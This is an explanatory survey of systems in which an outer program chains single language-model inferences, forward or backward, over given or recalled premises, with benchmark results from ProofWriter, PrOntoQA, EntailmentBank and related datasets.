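# Multi-step reasoning by a controller that chains language-model inferences, from given and recalled facts

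## What an outer controller does and where its premises come from

Some questions need several steps of reasoning because no single known fact answers them. A language model can attempt such a question in one go, or a controller, an ordinary program outside the model, can call it once for each inference. The controller keeps a store of statements in plain English. It prompts the model for one new statement that follows from a few of them, records the result, and repeats until it has an answer or runs out of permitted steps.

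*Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) describes this arrangement as an "outside loop" around a model. Groups at the Allen Institute for AI, DeepMind and Google did much of the early work on it between 2020 and 2022, and their systems differ in where the premises come from. Most use only given premises, so the input must contain every fact and rule they need. Entailer can also use recalled premises, which the model produces from what it learned in training and which may be false. The source of the premises affects what a finished chain proves and how it can go wrong.

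### The loop

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, set out one version of the loop in a few lines of pseudocode. The store starts as a context $C_0$, which holds the supplied facts and rules. At step $t$ the controller makes two calls to the model. One call receives the question and the store, and picks out a few statements to work from. The other receives only those statements, without the question, and produces a new statement $f_t$. The controller then updates the store,

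$$C_{t+1} = C_t \cup \{f_t\},$$

and moves on to step $t+1$. Something has to stop it. Creswell and colleagues simply ran a fixed number of steps and took the last inference as the answer.

With a direct answer, there is no loop: the model receives the context and question and outputs an answer, leaving no record of any reasoning inside the network. With chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning and then the answer in one continuous generation. A reader can inspect the reasoning, but no program intervenes between the steps. The question stays in the context throughout, so the model can introduce an unsupported fact or give an answer that does not follow from its steps. Creswell and colleagues point out that published chains of thought often pair wrong reasoning with a right answer. In their loop, the inference call never receives the question, so it cannot work towards a desired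 answer.

They also had a more practical motive. When they tested DeepMind's Gopher models on a large collection of logic tasks, the models did fairly well at single inferences but badly at chaining them. The largest, with 280 billion parameters, averaged only 13.6% above chance over 38 multiple-choice tasks. This figure explains why people built the loop, but models have improved so much since 2022 that it is weak evidence of what a current model can do unaided. The other reason for the loop is less dated. Each step has known inputs and one output, so a person or a second program can check it separately.

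### Forward and backward

A controller can chain rules of the form "if P then Q" forward from known facts or backward from the statement to be proved. In forward chaining, the system looks for a rule whose condition P matches statements already in the store, adds Q, and repeats this until the question is answered or nothing new can be added. In backward chaining, it looks for a rule whose conclusion Q matches the statement to be proved. The condition P then becomes one or more sub-goals, and the system treats each in the same way until the known facts settle it or no rule applies. *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) chains backward, using a language model to do the matching, while Selection-Inference chains forward.

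Both ideas come from automated reasoning and are much older than language models. They came into routine use in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which stored a specialist's knowledge as handwritten if–then rules. MYCIN, an expert system that diagnosed blood infections, worked mainly backward. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book on the system, gives this example: if A then B, if B then C, and A is known, therefore C. A forward system starts at A and arrives at C. A backward system starts at C, which requires B, which requires A, and then looks A up. The finished argument is the same and is valid for the same reasons, but the direction changes how many dead ends the system explores and how it determines when to stop.

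*Rule-Based Expert Systems*, from the University of Texas at Austin, outlines how MYCIN proves a goal. The program first checks the database, then looks for a rule that concludes the goal and tries to prove each of the rule's conditions. If there is no such rule, it asks the user. A missing premise therefore did not end the consultation, because a physician could supply it. A system with recalled premises puts the same kind of question to a language model, which has no patient to examine and no laboratory results to read.

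Using a language model also reduces the number of facts and rules that people must write for the controller. A classical rule engine matches symbols exactly. In an example from *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022), a program given the fact that influenza is contagious cannot conclude that flu is contagious until someone adds the fact that flu is another name for influenza and a rule for using it. A language model can usually make that match without these additions. NELLIE keeps a traditional backward-chaining engine written in Prolog, a logic programming language, and uses a model to generate the rules that experts once wrote by hand.

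### The paperclip and the scanner room

Suppose a hospital gives the system one rule, "Steel objects must stay out of the scanner room", and a visitor asks whether a paperclip may go in.

Forward chaining produces no new statements because the store contains a rule about steel objects but no statement that anything is a steel object. The controller therefore has to halt without an answer.

Backward chaining gets one step further before it stops. The goal is "A paperclip must stay out of the scanner room". The rule's conclusion matches this goal, so the controller replaces it with a sub-goal, "Paperclips are made of steel". It then searches the store for a fact or another rule that would establish this, and finds neither. The failure is still informative because the search ends on the missing statement.

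A better search order won't help, because the rule does not settle the question. Most early systems avoid this difficulty by design. Creswell and colleagues, for instance, assume that each problem comes with all the information needed to solve it. But people who write rules for hospitals leave out what everyone knows.

If the model adds "Paperclips are made of steel", a controller working forward has a fact that meets the rule's condition, and can infer "Paperclips must stay out of the scanner room" in one step. For a controller working backward, the added fact meets the sub-goal, and the original goal follows. Either way, the visitor gets an answer that is probably right.

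Tafjord and colleagues illustrate Entailer with the hypothesis "A paperclip is made of metal". The model generates two premises for it, that a paperclip is made of steel and that steel is a metal. When asked to score the first premise for truth, the same model returns 0.995. This score is the model's confidence in a premise it generated itself, and the premise isn't true of all paperclips, since some are plastic.

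### Connected, valid and sound chains

To say exactly what the extra premise does to the argument, it helps to have definitions. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, adapt four from textbook logic:

1. A reasoning step, written $\langle s, i \rangle$, couples a selection $s$, the statements it works from, with an inference $i$, the single statement it arrives at.
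2. A reasoning trace, written $\langle C, \mathcal{T} \rangle$, joins a context $C$, the statements available at the outset, to an ordered list $\mathcal{T}$ of such steps.
3. A trace is connected if every statement in every selection $s_k$ either belongs to $C$ or is the inference $i_j$ of some earlier step, $j < k$.
4. A trace is valid if it is connected and, in every step, $i$ logically follows from $s$.

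The two conditions for a valid trace, or chain, are checked in very different ways. A program can check connectedness by confirming that each premise is in the store, without interpreting the text, and a well-built controller can exclude any premise that isn't. Whether $i$ follows from $s$ depends on their meaning, and for that the system relies on the model. Creswell and Shanahan say their design guarantees valid traces only if the inference model makes no logical errors, and they do not claim that it makes none.

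In the paperclip example, $R$ is the hospital's rule, $P$ is "Paperclips are made of steel" and $K$ is "Paperclips must stay out of the scanner room". The context is $\{R\}$. The natural way to write the argument is as a single step, $\langle \{R, P\}, K \rangle$. The inference is good, but the chain is not connected, because $P$ is neither in the context nor the result of an earlier step.

One could leave $P$ out and write $\langle \{R\}, K \rangle$, which is how people usually talk and how a chain of thought may well put it. The chain is then connected, but the inference is bad because $K$ does not follow from the rule alone. One could also enter $P$ as a separate step, drawn from an empty selection, and use it in the next step. The definitions allow this, and every premise is accounted for, but "Paperclips are made of steel" is not a truth of logic, so it does not follow from an empty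 selection.

The right repair is to add $P$ to the context and mark it as an assumption. The chain from $\{R, P\}$ to $K$ is then connected and valid, but it proves only that paperclips must stay out if the rule holds and paperclips are steel, which is less than the visitor might think. Writing the assumption down lets a reader dispute it, which they could not do if they saw only the answer.

A valid chain can start from false premises. A valid chain whose starting premises are all true is called "sound", and only a sound chain guarantees a true conclusion. Before they added any filter for truth, Tafjord and colleagues found that their model would produce some sort of proof even for a false hypothesis. For example, it supported "A rabbit has six legs" with the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs. The conclusion follows from these premises, but the second one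 is absurd.

A system that works only from given premises can choose the wrong statements, draw a bad inference, or lack a premise it needs. If the input is false, whoever wrote it is at fault. Once the model supplies premises too, the system can also fail because the model supplied a false one, and better logic does not prevent this. The rabbit argument would pass any check of its inference, so someone or something also has to check its claims about the animals.

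A chain with a false premise or a bad step can also end on a true statement by luck. Random guessing, which produces no proof, gets about half of true-or-false questions right. Researchers therefore report answer accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, separately from proof accuracy, the share of chains that are correct.

Tafjord and colleagues call a tree of inferences a "valid chain of reasoning" only if its starting premises are also true, whereas logicians usually call such a chain "sound". "Follows from" can also mean two things. In the strict sense, entailment means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In the everyday sense, which much research on natural language adopts, a conclusion follows if a sensible person would draw it. The difference matters in the paperclip argument. If $P$ is a claim about every paperclip, it is false and the chain is unsound.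 If $P$ means that paperclips are typically steel, it is true, but it then follows only that this particular paperclip very probably has to stay outside.

### When no proof turns up

Without the recalled premise, the controller finds no proof that the paperclip must stay out. What it should report then depends on which of two conventions it follows. Reiter (1977) gave the standard account of both in *On Closed World Data Bases*. Under the open-world assumption, the system asserts only what it can prove, and it answers "unknown" when it can prove neither a statement nor its negation. Under the closed-world assumption, it treats as false any simple positive statement it cannot prove.

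The closed-world version suits a railway timetable, where if no train is listed at 9:15, there is no train at 9:15. artint.info's *Complete Knowledge Assumption* states the condition that the knowledge base must cover all the cases in which a statement would be true. The hospital's one-line rulebook falls far short of this. A closed-world system would be unable to prove that paperclips are steel, so it would conclude that they are not, find that the rule does not apply, and let the paperclip in. An open-world system would return "unknown", which is less convenient but much safer.

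This difference matters more when premises are recalled. Adding "Paperclips are made of steel" turns "unknown" into a definite answer in an open world, but in a closed world it reverses an answer the system has already given. The reliability of a closed-world answer therefore depends on how complete the store is, and everyday knowledge is what the store is most likely to lack.

"Unknown" is a little ambiguous, because Kazemi and colleagues' system returns it both when the premises neither support nor contradict the goal and when the search reaches its depth limit. In the second case, a proof may exist a step or two beyond that limit.

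### Three test sets

Most measurements of these systems come from a few collections of problems, and what a score means depends heavily on which collection it comes from.

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) introduced a system and a dataset, both also called **ProofWriter**. The dataset extends an earlier collection, RuleTaker. A program generates small theories in stiff English. For example, a theory might say that Charlie is blue and big, blue people are kind, kind people are young, and anyone both big and young is quiet. Proving that Charlie is quiet then takes three steps. The main data come in five sets of 100,000 questions each, with maximum proof depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, where depth 0 means looking up a stated fact. The closed-world version uses the labels True and False, and the open-world version adds Unknown. Every provable answer comes with all its proofs,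 and some questions in the deepest set have more than 3,000. A companion set, ParaRules, has theories that crowdworkers reworded into more natural English. Rules such as "blue people are kind" are stipulated, so these problems test whether a chain of reasoning is valid, not whether it is sound in the real world.

**PrOntoQA**, introduced by Saparov and He (2022) in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, uses plainer language and a stricter construction. Each problem describes a small hierarchy of categories in sentences like "Every cat is a carnivore", then places an individual in one category and asks whether something is true of it. Proofs take 1, 3 or 5 steps, and every step uses the same rule of inference, modus ponens. For example, if all cats are carnivores and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore. Because the sentences come from a simple grammar, a program can translate a model's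 written reasoning back into logic and check each step.

The hierarchies come in three versions. One uses invented words such as "wumpus", another uses real words in true statements, and the last uses real words in mostly false ones ("All mammals are cats"). This lets Saparov and He measure how much a model relies on what it already knows. They found that a 2022 OpenAI model, working by chain of thought, did much better on the true hierarchies and lost no accuracy there between three and five steps. They attribute this to the model using background knowledge to skip some of the steps, even though the problem supplied every premise. The invented words are therefore the better choice for testing whether a system works from its given premises, and Kazemi and colleagues used that version.

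*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduces **EntailmentBank**, a dataset of reasoning about the real world. Trained annotators took 1,840 grade-school science questions with their correct answers and wrote out how each answer follows from simple facts. A typical step combines "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" with the fact that reflective objects reflect light waves, and concludes that a mirror reflects light waves. The dataset has 5,881 such steps, an average of 3.2 per question. Half of the explanations, called entailment trees, have only one or two steps, and the longest have 17. Each step has to meet only the loose standard of entailment, which is that "a person would typically infer" the conclusion.

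Dalvi and colleagues set three tasks on this material. In the easiest, the system receives exactly the facts it needs and only has to assemble them. In the next, those facts are mixed with 15 to 20 irrelevant ones. In the hardest, the system has to find the facts in a whole corpus of science statements. The scoring for all three tasks treats the annotators' tree as the only correct one, ignoring the order of its parts, so a system that reaches the right conclusion by another good route loses marks. Such a route is unlikely when the input holds only the necessary facts and more likely with a full corpus. For the hardest task, Dalvi and colleagues therefore removed close alternatives to the needed facts, though they admit this precaution is not foolproof.

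## Forward chaining from given premises

A controller can chain forward without a plan by drawing every conclusion that the premises allow, then looking for the answer among them. The iterative version of ProofWriter works this way. Tafjord and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, to take a small theory as input and output one new fact that follows from it by a single rule, together with the statements the rule needed. The controller adds the fact to the theory and calls the model again. When the model outputs "None", the controller searches the accumulated facts for the statement in question. It answers True if it finds the statement and False if it finds the negation. If it finds neither, the open-world version answers Unknown.

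Working one step at a time made long proofs much more accurate. Tafjord and colleagues also trained a version that writes the answer and the whole proof at once. They trained both versions on problems of up to three steps and tested them on problems of up to five. On the five-step open-world problems, the all-at-once version got 93.7% of the answers right but only 35.1% of the proofs, while the iterative version got 98.8% and 86.4%. The iterative version can handle a five-step proof the same way as a shorter one because each call still generates one step, whereas the all-at-once version has to write a longer proof than any in its training data.

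Forward chaining also derives facts that the question doesn't require. If the theory about Charlie, who is blue and therefore kind and therefore young, also says that Erin is blue, the system proves that Erin is kind and young even when the question is only about Charlie. Theories in the deepest ProofWriter set imply nine or ten facts on average and 21 at most, so the wasted work is tolerable there, but it would not be with hundreds of rules. Every new fact also lengthens the input, and T5 by default accepts only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Tafjord and colleagues themselves call the method "inefficient and unguided".

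Unlike a search that follows only promising inferences, an exhaustive search can establish that a statement is unprovable, provided the model misses no implications. An answer of "Unknown" can then be trusted. The model's list of implications matched the true list exactly for 94.8% of the deepest open-world theories.

### Selection-Inference, step by step

Selection-Inference uses the question to choose what to work on at each pass of its loop. For the selection, the model receives a prompt with a few worked examples, followed by the store and the question. The examples show selections in a fixed form: a rule, then "We know that", then one or more facts. The simplest method would be to let the model write the selection itself. Creswell and colleagues tried this and found that the model often made up facts. They therefore had the program compute how probable each statement in the store is,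 according to the model, as the next piece of the selection. The program takes the most probable one,

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in C_t} \; \log p(r \mid \text{examples}, C_t, q, s),$$

where $q$ is the question, $C_t$ is the store and $s$ is the selection so far. It appends $r^{*}$ to $s$ and scores the store again to find the next piece. On ProofWriter problems the word "Therefore" competes with the statements, and selection ends when that word wins or when the program has picked two facts.

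This excludes recalled facts from the selection. The model may assign "Paperclips are made of steel" a far higher probability than anything in the hospital's rulebook, but the program never scores that sentence because it is not in the store.

The inference call uses a different prompt, which contains worked examples of selections with their conclusions, followed only by the current selection. The program takes the first sentence of the output as the new statement $f_t$. If the selection contains only the rule that steel objects must stay out of the scanner room, paperclips don't appear in the prompt and are unlikely to appear in the output.

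This restriction is weaker than the one on selection, because the model can still use anything it learned in training. Suppose the store also contains "The visitor is carrying a paperclip", and the program selects this fact along with the rule. The model might well conclude that the visitor's paperclip must stay outside. The chain would then be connected but invalid, because the model relied on the recalled fact that paperclips are steel without stating it.

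Finally, the controller adds $f_t$ to the store. Nothing else can be added, so a reader can trace every later premise back to the input. But the controller adds bad inferences as well as good ones, and later steps can select the bad ones as if they were given facts. Creswell and colleagues list a verifier for new inferences as future work. A merely useless inference does less harm. In one puzzle about the colour of Greg, a lion, the system first inferred that swans are often grey. At the next step it selected the facts about Brian, a white lion, and inferred that lions are often white, which was enough to reach the right answer.

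### The 2022 scores

Creswell and colleagues tested the loop on ten tasks with a 7-billion-parameter Gopher model. Five tasks came from bAbI, a collection of toy stories about people moving between rooms and animals that fear one another. The rest were ProofWriter problems at five depths. The model had five worked examples in its prompt and no extra training. These were the average scores:

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 280 billion parameters |
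|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, written out | 2.94% | 31.19% |
| Direct answer, chosen from a list | 57.31% | 51.45% |
| Chain of thought | 41.32% | 44.03% |
| Selection-Inference | 58.75% | – |

Much of the jump from 2.94% to 58.75% comes from the answer format. A written answer had to match the expected string exactly, which the small model rarely managed without help. The same model scored 57.31% when it chose from a list, where guessing also earns marks. Chain of thought is a fairer comparison, because there too the model saw worked reasoning and had to write out its answer. The loop scored 17 points higher than chain of thought, using a model one-fortieth the size of the largest Gopher.

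The loop ran for exactly as many steps as each ProofWriter problem required, so the controller was in effect given the proof's length in advance. Creswell and colleagues removed the questions whose answer was Unknown and counted a statement as False if the system never derived it. A chain that made no progress was therefore right about half the time. On the ProofWriter tasks the loop averaged 57.93%, not far above chance, and its lead over the other methods shrank as the proofs grew longer.

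They then fine-tuned the model on examples of single ProofWriter steps, and the average rose to 78.95%. Selection was much harder to learn than inference. The inference model passed 99% accuracy after 300 updates. The selection model took 40,000 updates, about 50 hours on one of Google's AI chips, to get above 80% at most depths, and it did worst on the longest proofs. Inference requires only the few statements the model receives, but the right first selection in a five-step proof depends on the four steps still to come. Creswell and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this need for planning.

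### Labels, halting and search

*Faithful Reasoning* describes the successor system, which kept the loop but changed how it selects, stops and recovers from a bad choice. Creswell and Shanahan built it from DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla models and fine-tuned each component separately.

Every statement in the store now has a label. The selection model writes something like "sent 4. We know that sent 2 and sent 1", and a program replaces the labels with the statements they stand for. Selection takes one generation, whereas Selection-Inference had to score the entire store several times. As in Selection-Inference, the model can select only statements in the store, because no others have labels.

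A model called the halter decides when to stop, in place of a fixed number of steps. After each inference, it receives the question and the new statement, and outputs whether they are enough for an answer. If they are, it receives a second prompt with the new statement and the answer options, and picks the option that best matches the statement. The question is left out of this prompt because a model that had both the question and the options could answer from memory. If the halter never outputs "Yes" within the permitted steps, the system returns "Unknown". Even when given the annotators' own proofs on a multiple-choice version of EntailmentBank, the halter chose the right answer only 88.8% of the time.

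The last addition is a value function, a model that scores unfinished chains. To train it, Creswell and Shanahan took correct partial proofs, swapped one needed statement for a random one, had the inference model draw a conclusion from the result, and labelled that chain "incorrect". A step counts as correct only if it is valid and lies on the shortest known proof, so even a valid detour counts against a chain. The scores guide a beam search, which develops several chains side by side and drops the weak ones. The system samples $P$ possible first steps and keeps the best $B$. It then extends each of these in $P$ ways, keeps the best $B$ of the $B \times P$ results, and repeats this until every surviving chain has halted.

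On five-step ProofWriter problems, search raised the system's accuracy from 38.4% to 63.4%. On one-step problems, it raised accuracy only from 98.3% to 99.4%. The five-step score without search is worse than guessing true or false would give because the system could also answer "Unknown", which counted as wrong. When Creswell and Shanahan excluded those answers, accuracy on ProofWriter was nearly perfect at every depth, so most of the errors came from failing to find a proof.

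Without search, the stepwise system scored 38.4% on the five-step problems, while a baseline that wrote its whole proof at once and passed it to the same halter scored 44.6%. With search, the baseline rose only to 56.8%. A value function trained on EntailmentBank's science questions worked almost as well on ProofWriter's invented theories (61.7%) as one trained on ProofWriter itself, so it had learned something about good steps that did not depend on the subject.

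### Taking the premises away

Creswell and Shanahan also checked whether the answers depended on the supplied premises, first by counting invented facts. On EntailmentBank, the stepwise system used a statement from outside the context in at most 1% of problems, and they attribute these cases to badly formed labels. A baseline that wrote its proof and answer together invented facts in 10% of problems when the context held only the necessary facts, and in 60% when it also held irrelevant ones.

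The low figure for the stepwise system mainly confirms that the labels work as intended. More interestingly, none of the baselines invented facts in more than 4% of ProofWriter problems at any depth. Perhaps models have little to recall about invented theories, but plenty of half-relevant knowledge when a question is about mirrors or weather. That knowledge can also be correct. On the harder EntailmentBank task, the baseline that passed its proof to the halter, also with search, got 76.2% of answers right while inventing facts in 40% of problems. The stepwise system got 72.9% right. Keeping recalled facts out makes a chain easier to check, but can slightly reduce the number of correct answers.

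Next they gave each EntailmentBank question the context of a different question. The stepwise system, run without search, answered 9.4% correctly, against 30.0% for the baseline that wrote its proof and answer together. They take this as a sign that the baseline relied on knowledge stored in its weights. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because these questions usually offer four options, so blind guessing would get about a quarter of them right, and the baseline had no way to answer "Unknown". The test does show that the stepwise system seldom gives a right answer when its premises are irrelevant to the question.

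In a companion test on ProofWriter, Creswell and Shanahan deleted the facts and left only the rules, which made every proof impossible. The baseline's accuracy fell by 4.3 points, to 61.2%, so the facts had contributed little to its answers. Creswell and Shanahan suspect the baseline looked for a rule whose conclusion resembled the question and guessed from that. The stepwise system's accuracy fell by 48.8 points, to 29.5%, and it correctly returned "Unknown" in 69.7% of cases.

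### A bad step in a connected chain

None of these tests establishes that each conclusion follows from its premises. Creswell and colleagues print a chain from their fine-tuned system in which one does not. The theory includes the rules that if Erin is smart and rough then she is white, and that anything blue and white is not quiet. It also says that Erin is green, rough and blue, but does not say that she is smart. The system selected the first rule and the facts that Erin is green and rough, and inferred that she is white. It then combined this with the fact that she is blue and concluded that she is not quiet.

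The answer is correct, so the chain counts as a success under answer accuracy. The chain is also connected, but the inference that Erin is white is invalid because one of the rule's conditions is missing. The theory also contains the rule that rough things are white, which would have given the same result validly.

The mistake began when the selection step paired a rule with a fact that did not fit it, and the inference model produced a conclusion anyway. In all its training examples, something followed from the selection, so it was never trained to output that nothing follows. Creswell and Shanahan warn that two unrelated statements may lead their own inference model to a nonsensical conclusion. Given correct selections, that model was right at least 99.9% of the time on ProofWriter, but on EntailmentBank only 64% of its inferences passed an automatic test of similarity to the annotators'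 wording. The test marks down some good paraphrases, so the true accuracy is probably higher, though unlikely to be near 99%.

A model can also make an invalid inference from the right premises. *LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) gives an example from a failed ProofWriter proof, in which the model concludes that Anne is round because Anne is blue and round people are blue. Both premises are in the theory, but the model applied the rule backwards.

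### Missing and unneeded premises

Inference is fairly reliable when the right premises are selected, at least on simple theories, so most of the difficulty is in selecting them. Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025), in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, define the task as finding, for a knowledge base $\mathcal{KB}$ and a hypothesis $H$, a subset $\mathcal{P} \subseteq \mathcal{KB}$ such that $H$ follows from $\mathcal{P}$ but not from any proper subset of $\mathcal{P}$. A selection can therefore fail by omitting a necessary premise or including an unnecessary one.

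In standard logic, an argument can fail because a necessary premise is missing, but adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid. An extra premise only gives a symbolic prover one more statement to search through. Creswell and colleagues found, however, that their language models did worse when irrelevant facts accompanied the relevant ones, and He and Roy report that superfluous premises lead to failed or inaccurate inferences.

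A model can miss a rule that applies directly. In another failed proof printed by He and Roy, the task is to determine whether the cat eats the bald eagle. One of the eight given rules is that anything that chases the dog eats the bald eagle. The model correctly derives that the cat chases the dog, but then concludes that no rule leads from there to the cat eating the eagle.

Vargas Guzmán and colleagues studied premise selection with syllogisms, arguments made up of statements such as "All a are b" and "No b are c". They used invented words, so that the models had no facts to recall, and built each knowledge base so that every provable hypothesis had exactly one minimal set of premises. Any departure from that set is therefore an error, whereas in EntailmentBank a different proof may be as good as the annotators'.

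Two fine-tuned models, one of them OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, coped to some extent with longer arguments after training on short ones. Models trained only on long arguments did much worse at picking premises for the short arguments contained in those long ones. For example, a model might find the three premises, starting with "All a are b", that show all a are d, but fail to find the two that show all a are c. A system that had learned how the premises fit together should find the shorter task easier, so the result suggests that the models had partly learned what a typical selection of premises looks like.

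In Vargas Guzmán and colleagues' proposed system, such errors waste time but cannot produce an invalid proof, because the language model only suggests premises and a symbolic prover constructs the argument. Without suggestions, the prover may have to consider up to $n(n-1)$ intermediate statements at each step, where $n$ is the number of terms in the knowledge base. With 20 terms this is 380, each leading to further choices. A good suggestion saves most of that search.

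### Matching rules by program

Alternatively, a program can select the premises and the model can draw the conclusion. In *Symbolic Working Memory Enhances Language Models for Complex Rule Application*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) store each fact and rule in both English and Prolog notation. The program looks for facts that fit a rule's conditions without conflict. For example, one rule is that if B is A's sister and C is B's brother, then C is A's brother. "Mary is John's sister" fits with "James is Mary's brother" but not with "Clarence is Timmy's brother", because B would have to be both Mary and Timmy. The model then receives the rule and the matching facts in English and writes the conclusion. Each new match must use at least one fact from the previous round, which stops the system from repeating itself.

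Like iterative ProofWriter, this method searches exhaustively, but the program does the searching with little compute and calls the model only for rules that apply. With GPT-4, accuracy rose from 83.83% with chain of thought to 92.34% on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships, and from 61.33% to 77.33% on ProofWriter problems of three to five steps. The method completed only about two-thirds of the problems in each set and fell back on chain of thought for the rest, so these averages partly reflect chain of thought's accuracy. On the problems it completed, it was right every time on CLUTRR and 85.57% of the time on ProofWriter. One common cause of failure was the translation into symbols. If the text expresses one relationship in two ways, the program may treat them as different relationships and miss the match.

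Wang and colleagues then gave only the selection back to the model. Accuracy on CLUTRR fell to 82.98%, slightly below plain chain of thought, but on five-step ProofWriter problems it barely changed, falling from 74.67% to 73.33%. They attribute the difference to the fact that a ProofWriter problem involves reasoning about a single object, while a CLUTRR family puzzle requires the model to distinguish between many people. When a program drew the conclusions as well as making the selection, ProofWriter accuracy dropped to 52.00%. Exact matching helps to find premises, but it works poorly with the varied wording of the rules.

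### LogicTree

In LogicTree, He and Roy leave selection to the model but split it into smaller searches. They see a difficulty in rules with two conditions, because the model must find three statements that fit together, two facts and a rule. With 20 facts and 10 such rules, there are 1,900 combinations. LogicTree starts from one fact, looks for rules that it satisfies at least in part, and then looks for whatever is still missing. Each search is a single pass through a list.

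Suppose the controller starts from the fact that the bald eagle likes the dog. One call to the model returns the rule that anyone who needs the dog and likes the dog also likes the tiger. Another call tries to apply the rule and finds that one of its conditions is unmet. A further call searches the store for the missing fact, that the bald eagle needs the dog, and finds it. The model can now infer that the bald eagle likes the tiger, and a last call compares this with the hypothesis. If the comparison does not settle the question, the controller continues depth-first from the new fact, backtracking only when a line of reasoning can go no further. All branches share one store, so a fact derived on a failed branch can still meet a rule's condition on another. With GPT-4o, removing the shared store lowered proof accuracy on ProofWriter from 97.0% to 90.0%.

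In Selection-Inference, the model receives the question whenever it selects. In LogicTree, only the comparison call receives the hypothesis, so a separate program, which contains no language model, steers the search by ranking facts and rules by how far their subjects and predicates overlap. For example, if the hypothesis is that Kevin is uncomfortable, a rule that ends "the person is uncomfortable" goes to the front. On ProofWriter, the search took an average of 23.5 steps with this crude ranking, 30.6 when the language model did the ranking, and 47.0 in random order. He and Roy found no invented premises among LogicTree's errors.

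All methods in the comparison below use GPT-4o. In tree of thoughts, the model proposes several possible next steps and a program searches among them. He and Roy checked the proofs by hand and counted a proof as correct only if every step in the final chain was valid. The last column gives the number of written steps for chain of thought and the number of calls to the model for the other methods.

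| Method | Proof accuracy, ProofWriter | Proof accuracy, five datasets | Average steps or calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 73.5% | 72.0% | 4.4 |
| Selection-Inference | 68.0% | 70.4% | 17.0 |
| Tree of thoughts | 91.0% | 83.1% | 15.7 |
| LogicTree | 97.0% | 95.6% | 20.3 |

Selection-Inference beat chain of thought by 17 points in 2022 but no longer beat it when a rival group reimplemented it. A rival's reimplementation calls for some caution, but the result agrees with what Wang and colleagues saw on CLUTRR when they let the model select. The simple loop lost its advantage as models got better at writing out their own reasoning.

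He and Roy traced the problem to wasted steps. Selection-Inference begins each step from the whole store, and nothing ties the next selection to the last conclusion. It often picks a rule and facts that don't fit together, which produces no inference, or it derives a fact it already has. They capped it at ten rounds because new facts had usually stopped appearing by then. It made nearly as many calls as LogicTree but achieved much less. *Faithful Reasoning* shows the same weakness in one of its value function's highest-scoring chains, which derives the same fact three times in a row.

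LogicTree with GPT-4o also outscored two OpenAI reasoning models, which generate a long hidden chain of thought before answering. On average, it beat o1-mini by 11.1 points and o3-mini by 7.6. All three models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result doesn't show whether the reasoning models of 2026 would gain anything from such a controller.

LogicTree had its lowest score, 78.7%, on LogicNLI, a dataset with many premises and only one route to each proof. It also requires a complete set of facts and rules, given in separate lists.

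## Backward chaining from given premises

A backward system starts from the statement it has to prove and considers only the rules that could establish it, whereas a forward system has to choose inferences before it is clear which will matter. Kazemi and colleagues at Google Research built LAMBADA, which applies backward chaining to theories written in plain English. An ordinary program runs the search and uses four kinds of call to a language model to interpret the text. Each kind of call has a few worked examples in its prompt, and the team did not train the model any further.

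### LAMBADA's recursion

The controller receives facts, rules, a goal $G$ and a depth limit $D$. It then works through these steps:

1. The fact check looks for a direct answer. The model picks the fact most relevant to $G$ and judges whether it states $G$, contradicts it or does neither. If it does neither, the controller removes that fact and tries once more. A fact that states the goal ends the search with "proved", and a fact that contradicts it ends the search with "disproved".
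2. If the fact check finds nothing and $D = 0$, the controller returns "unknown".
3. Rule selection finds the rules whose conclusions match $G$, an operation that logicians call unification. The model first writes out the conclusion of every rule, which it does only once per problem, and then marks the rules that apply. A rule that concludes the opposite of $G$ also counts, because it could disprove the goal.
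4. Goal decomposition turns a rule's conditions into sub-goals. For the goal "Eric is blue" and the rule "Rough, cold people are blue", these are "Eric is rough" and "Eric is cold". The controller runs the whole procedure on each sub-goal with the limit $D - 1$. As soon as one returns anything other than "proved", the controller drops the rule and tries the next.
5. Once every condition of a rule holds, the sign-agreement call compares the rule's conclusion with the goal. If both are positive or both negative, the controller returns "proved", and otherwise "disproved".

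If no chain of rules connects the goal to the given premises, the answer is "unknown". The controller tries shorter rules first because they probably have fewer conditions to prove. It also stores earlier results to avoid working on the same sub-goal twice, and it abandons any branch that returns to a goal it is already trying to prove.

### A proof with a dead end

Take a theory with two facts, "Charlie is blue" and "Charlie is big", and three rules:

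- Rule 1: Rough people are quiet.
- Rule 2: Big, young people are quiet.
- Rule 3: Blue people are young.

The goal is "Charlie is quiet" and the depth limit is 2. Neither fact proves or disproves the goal, so the controller looks for matching rules and finds Rules 1 and 2. Rule 1 is shorter, so the controller tries it first. Its condition becomes the sub-goal "Charlie is rough", with a depth limit of 1. No fact is about roughness and no rule has it as a conclusion, so this branch returns "unknown" and the controller abandons Rule 1.

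Rule 2 produces two sub-goals. The fact check proves "Charlie is big" at once. The facts do not include "Charlie is young", but Rule 3 would establish it if Charlie is blue. The controller checks "Charlie is blue" with a limit of 0, which lets it consult facts but not apply more rules. A fact confirms that Charlie is blue, so Charlie is young. Both conditions of Rule 2 now hold, and its conclusion has the same sign as the goal, so the controller returns "proved". The finished proof has two steps and does not include Rule 1, although the search used several calls on it.

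The goal "Charlie is not quiet" leads to the same search, but the sign-agreement call finds a mismatch, so the controller returns "disproved". It returns "unknown" for "Charlie is kind" because the theory contains nothing about kindness. With a depth limit of 1, it would return "unknown" even for "Charlie is quiet", because the search would reach "Charlie is young" with no depth left to apply Rule 3.

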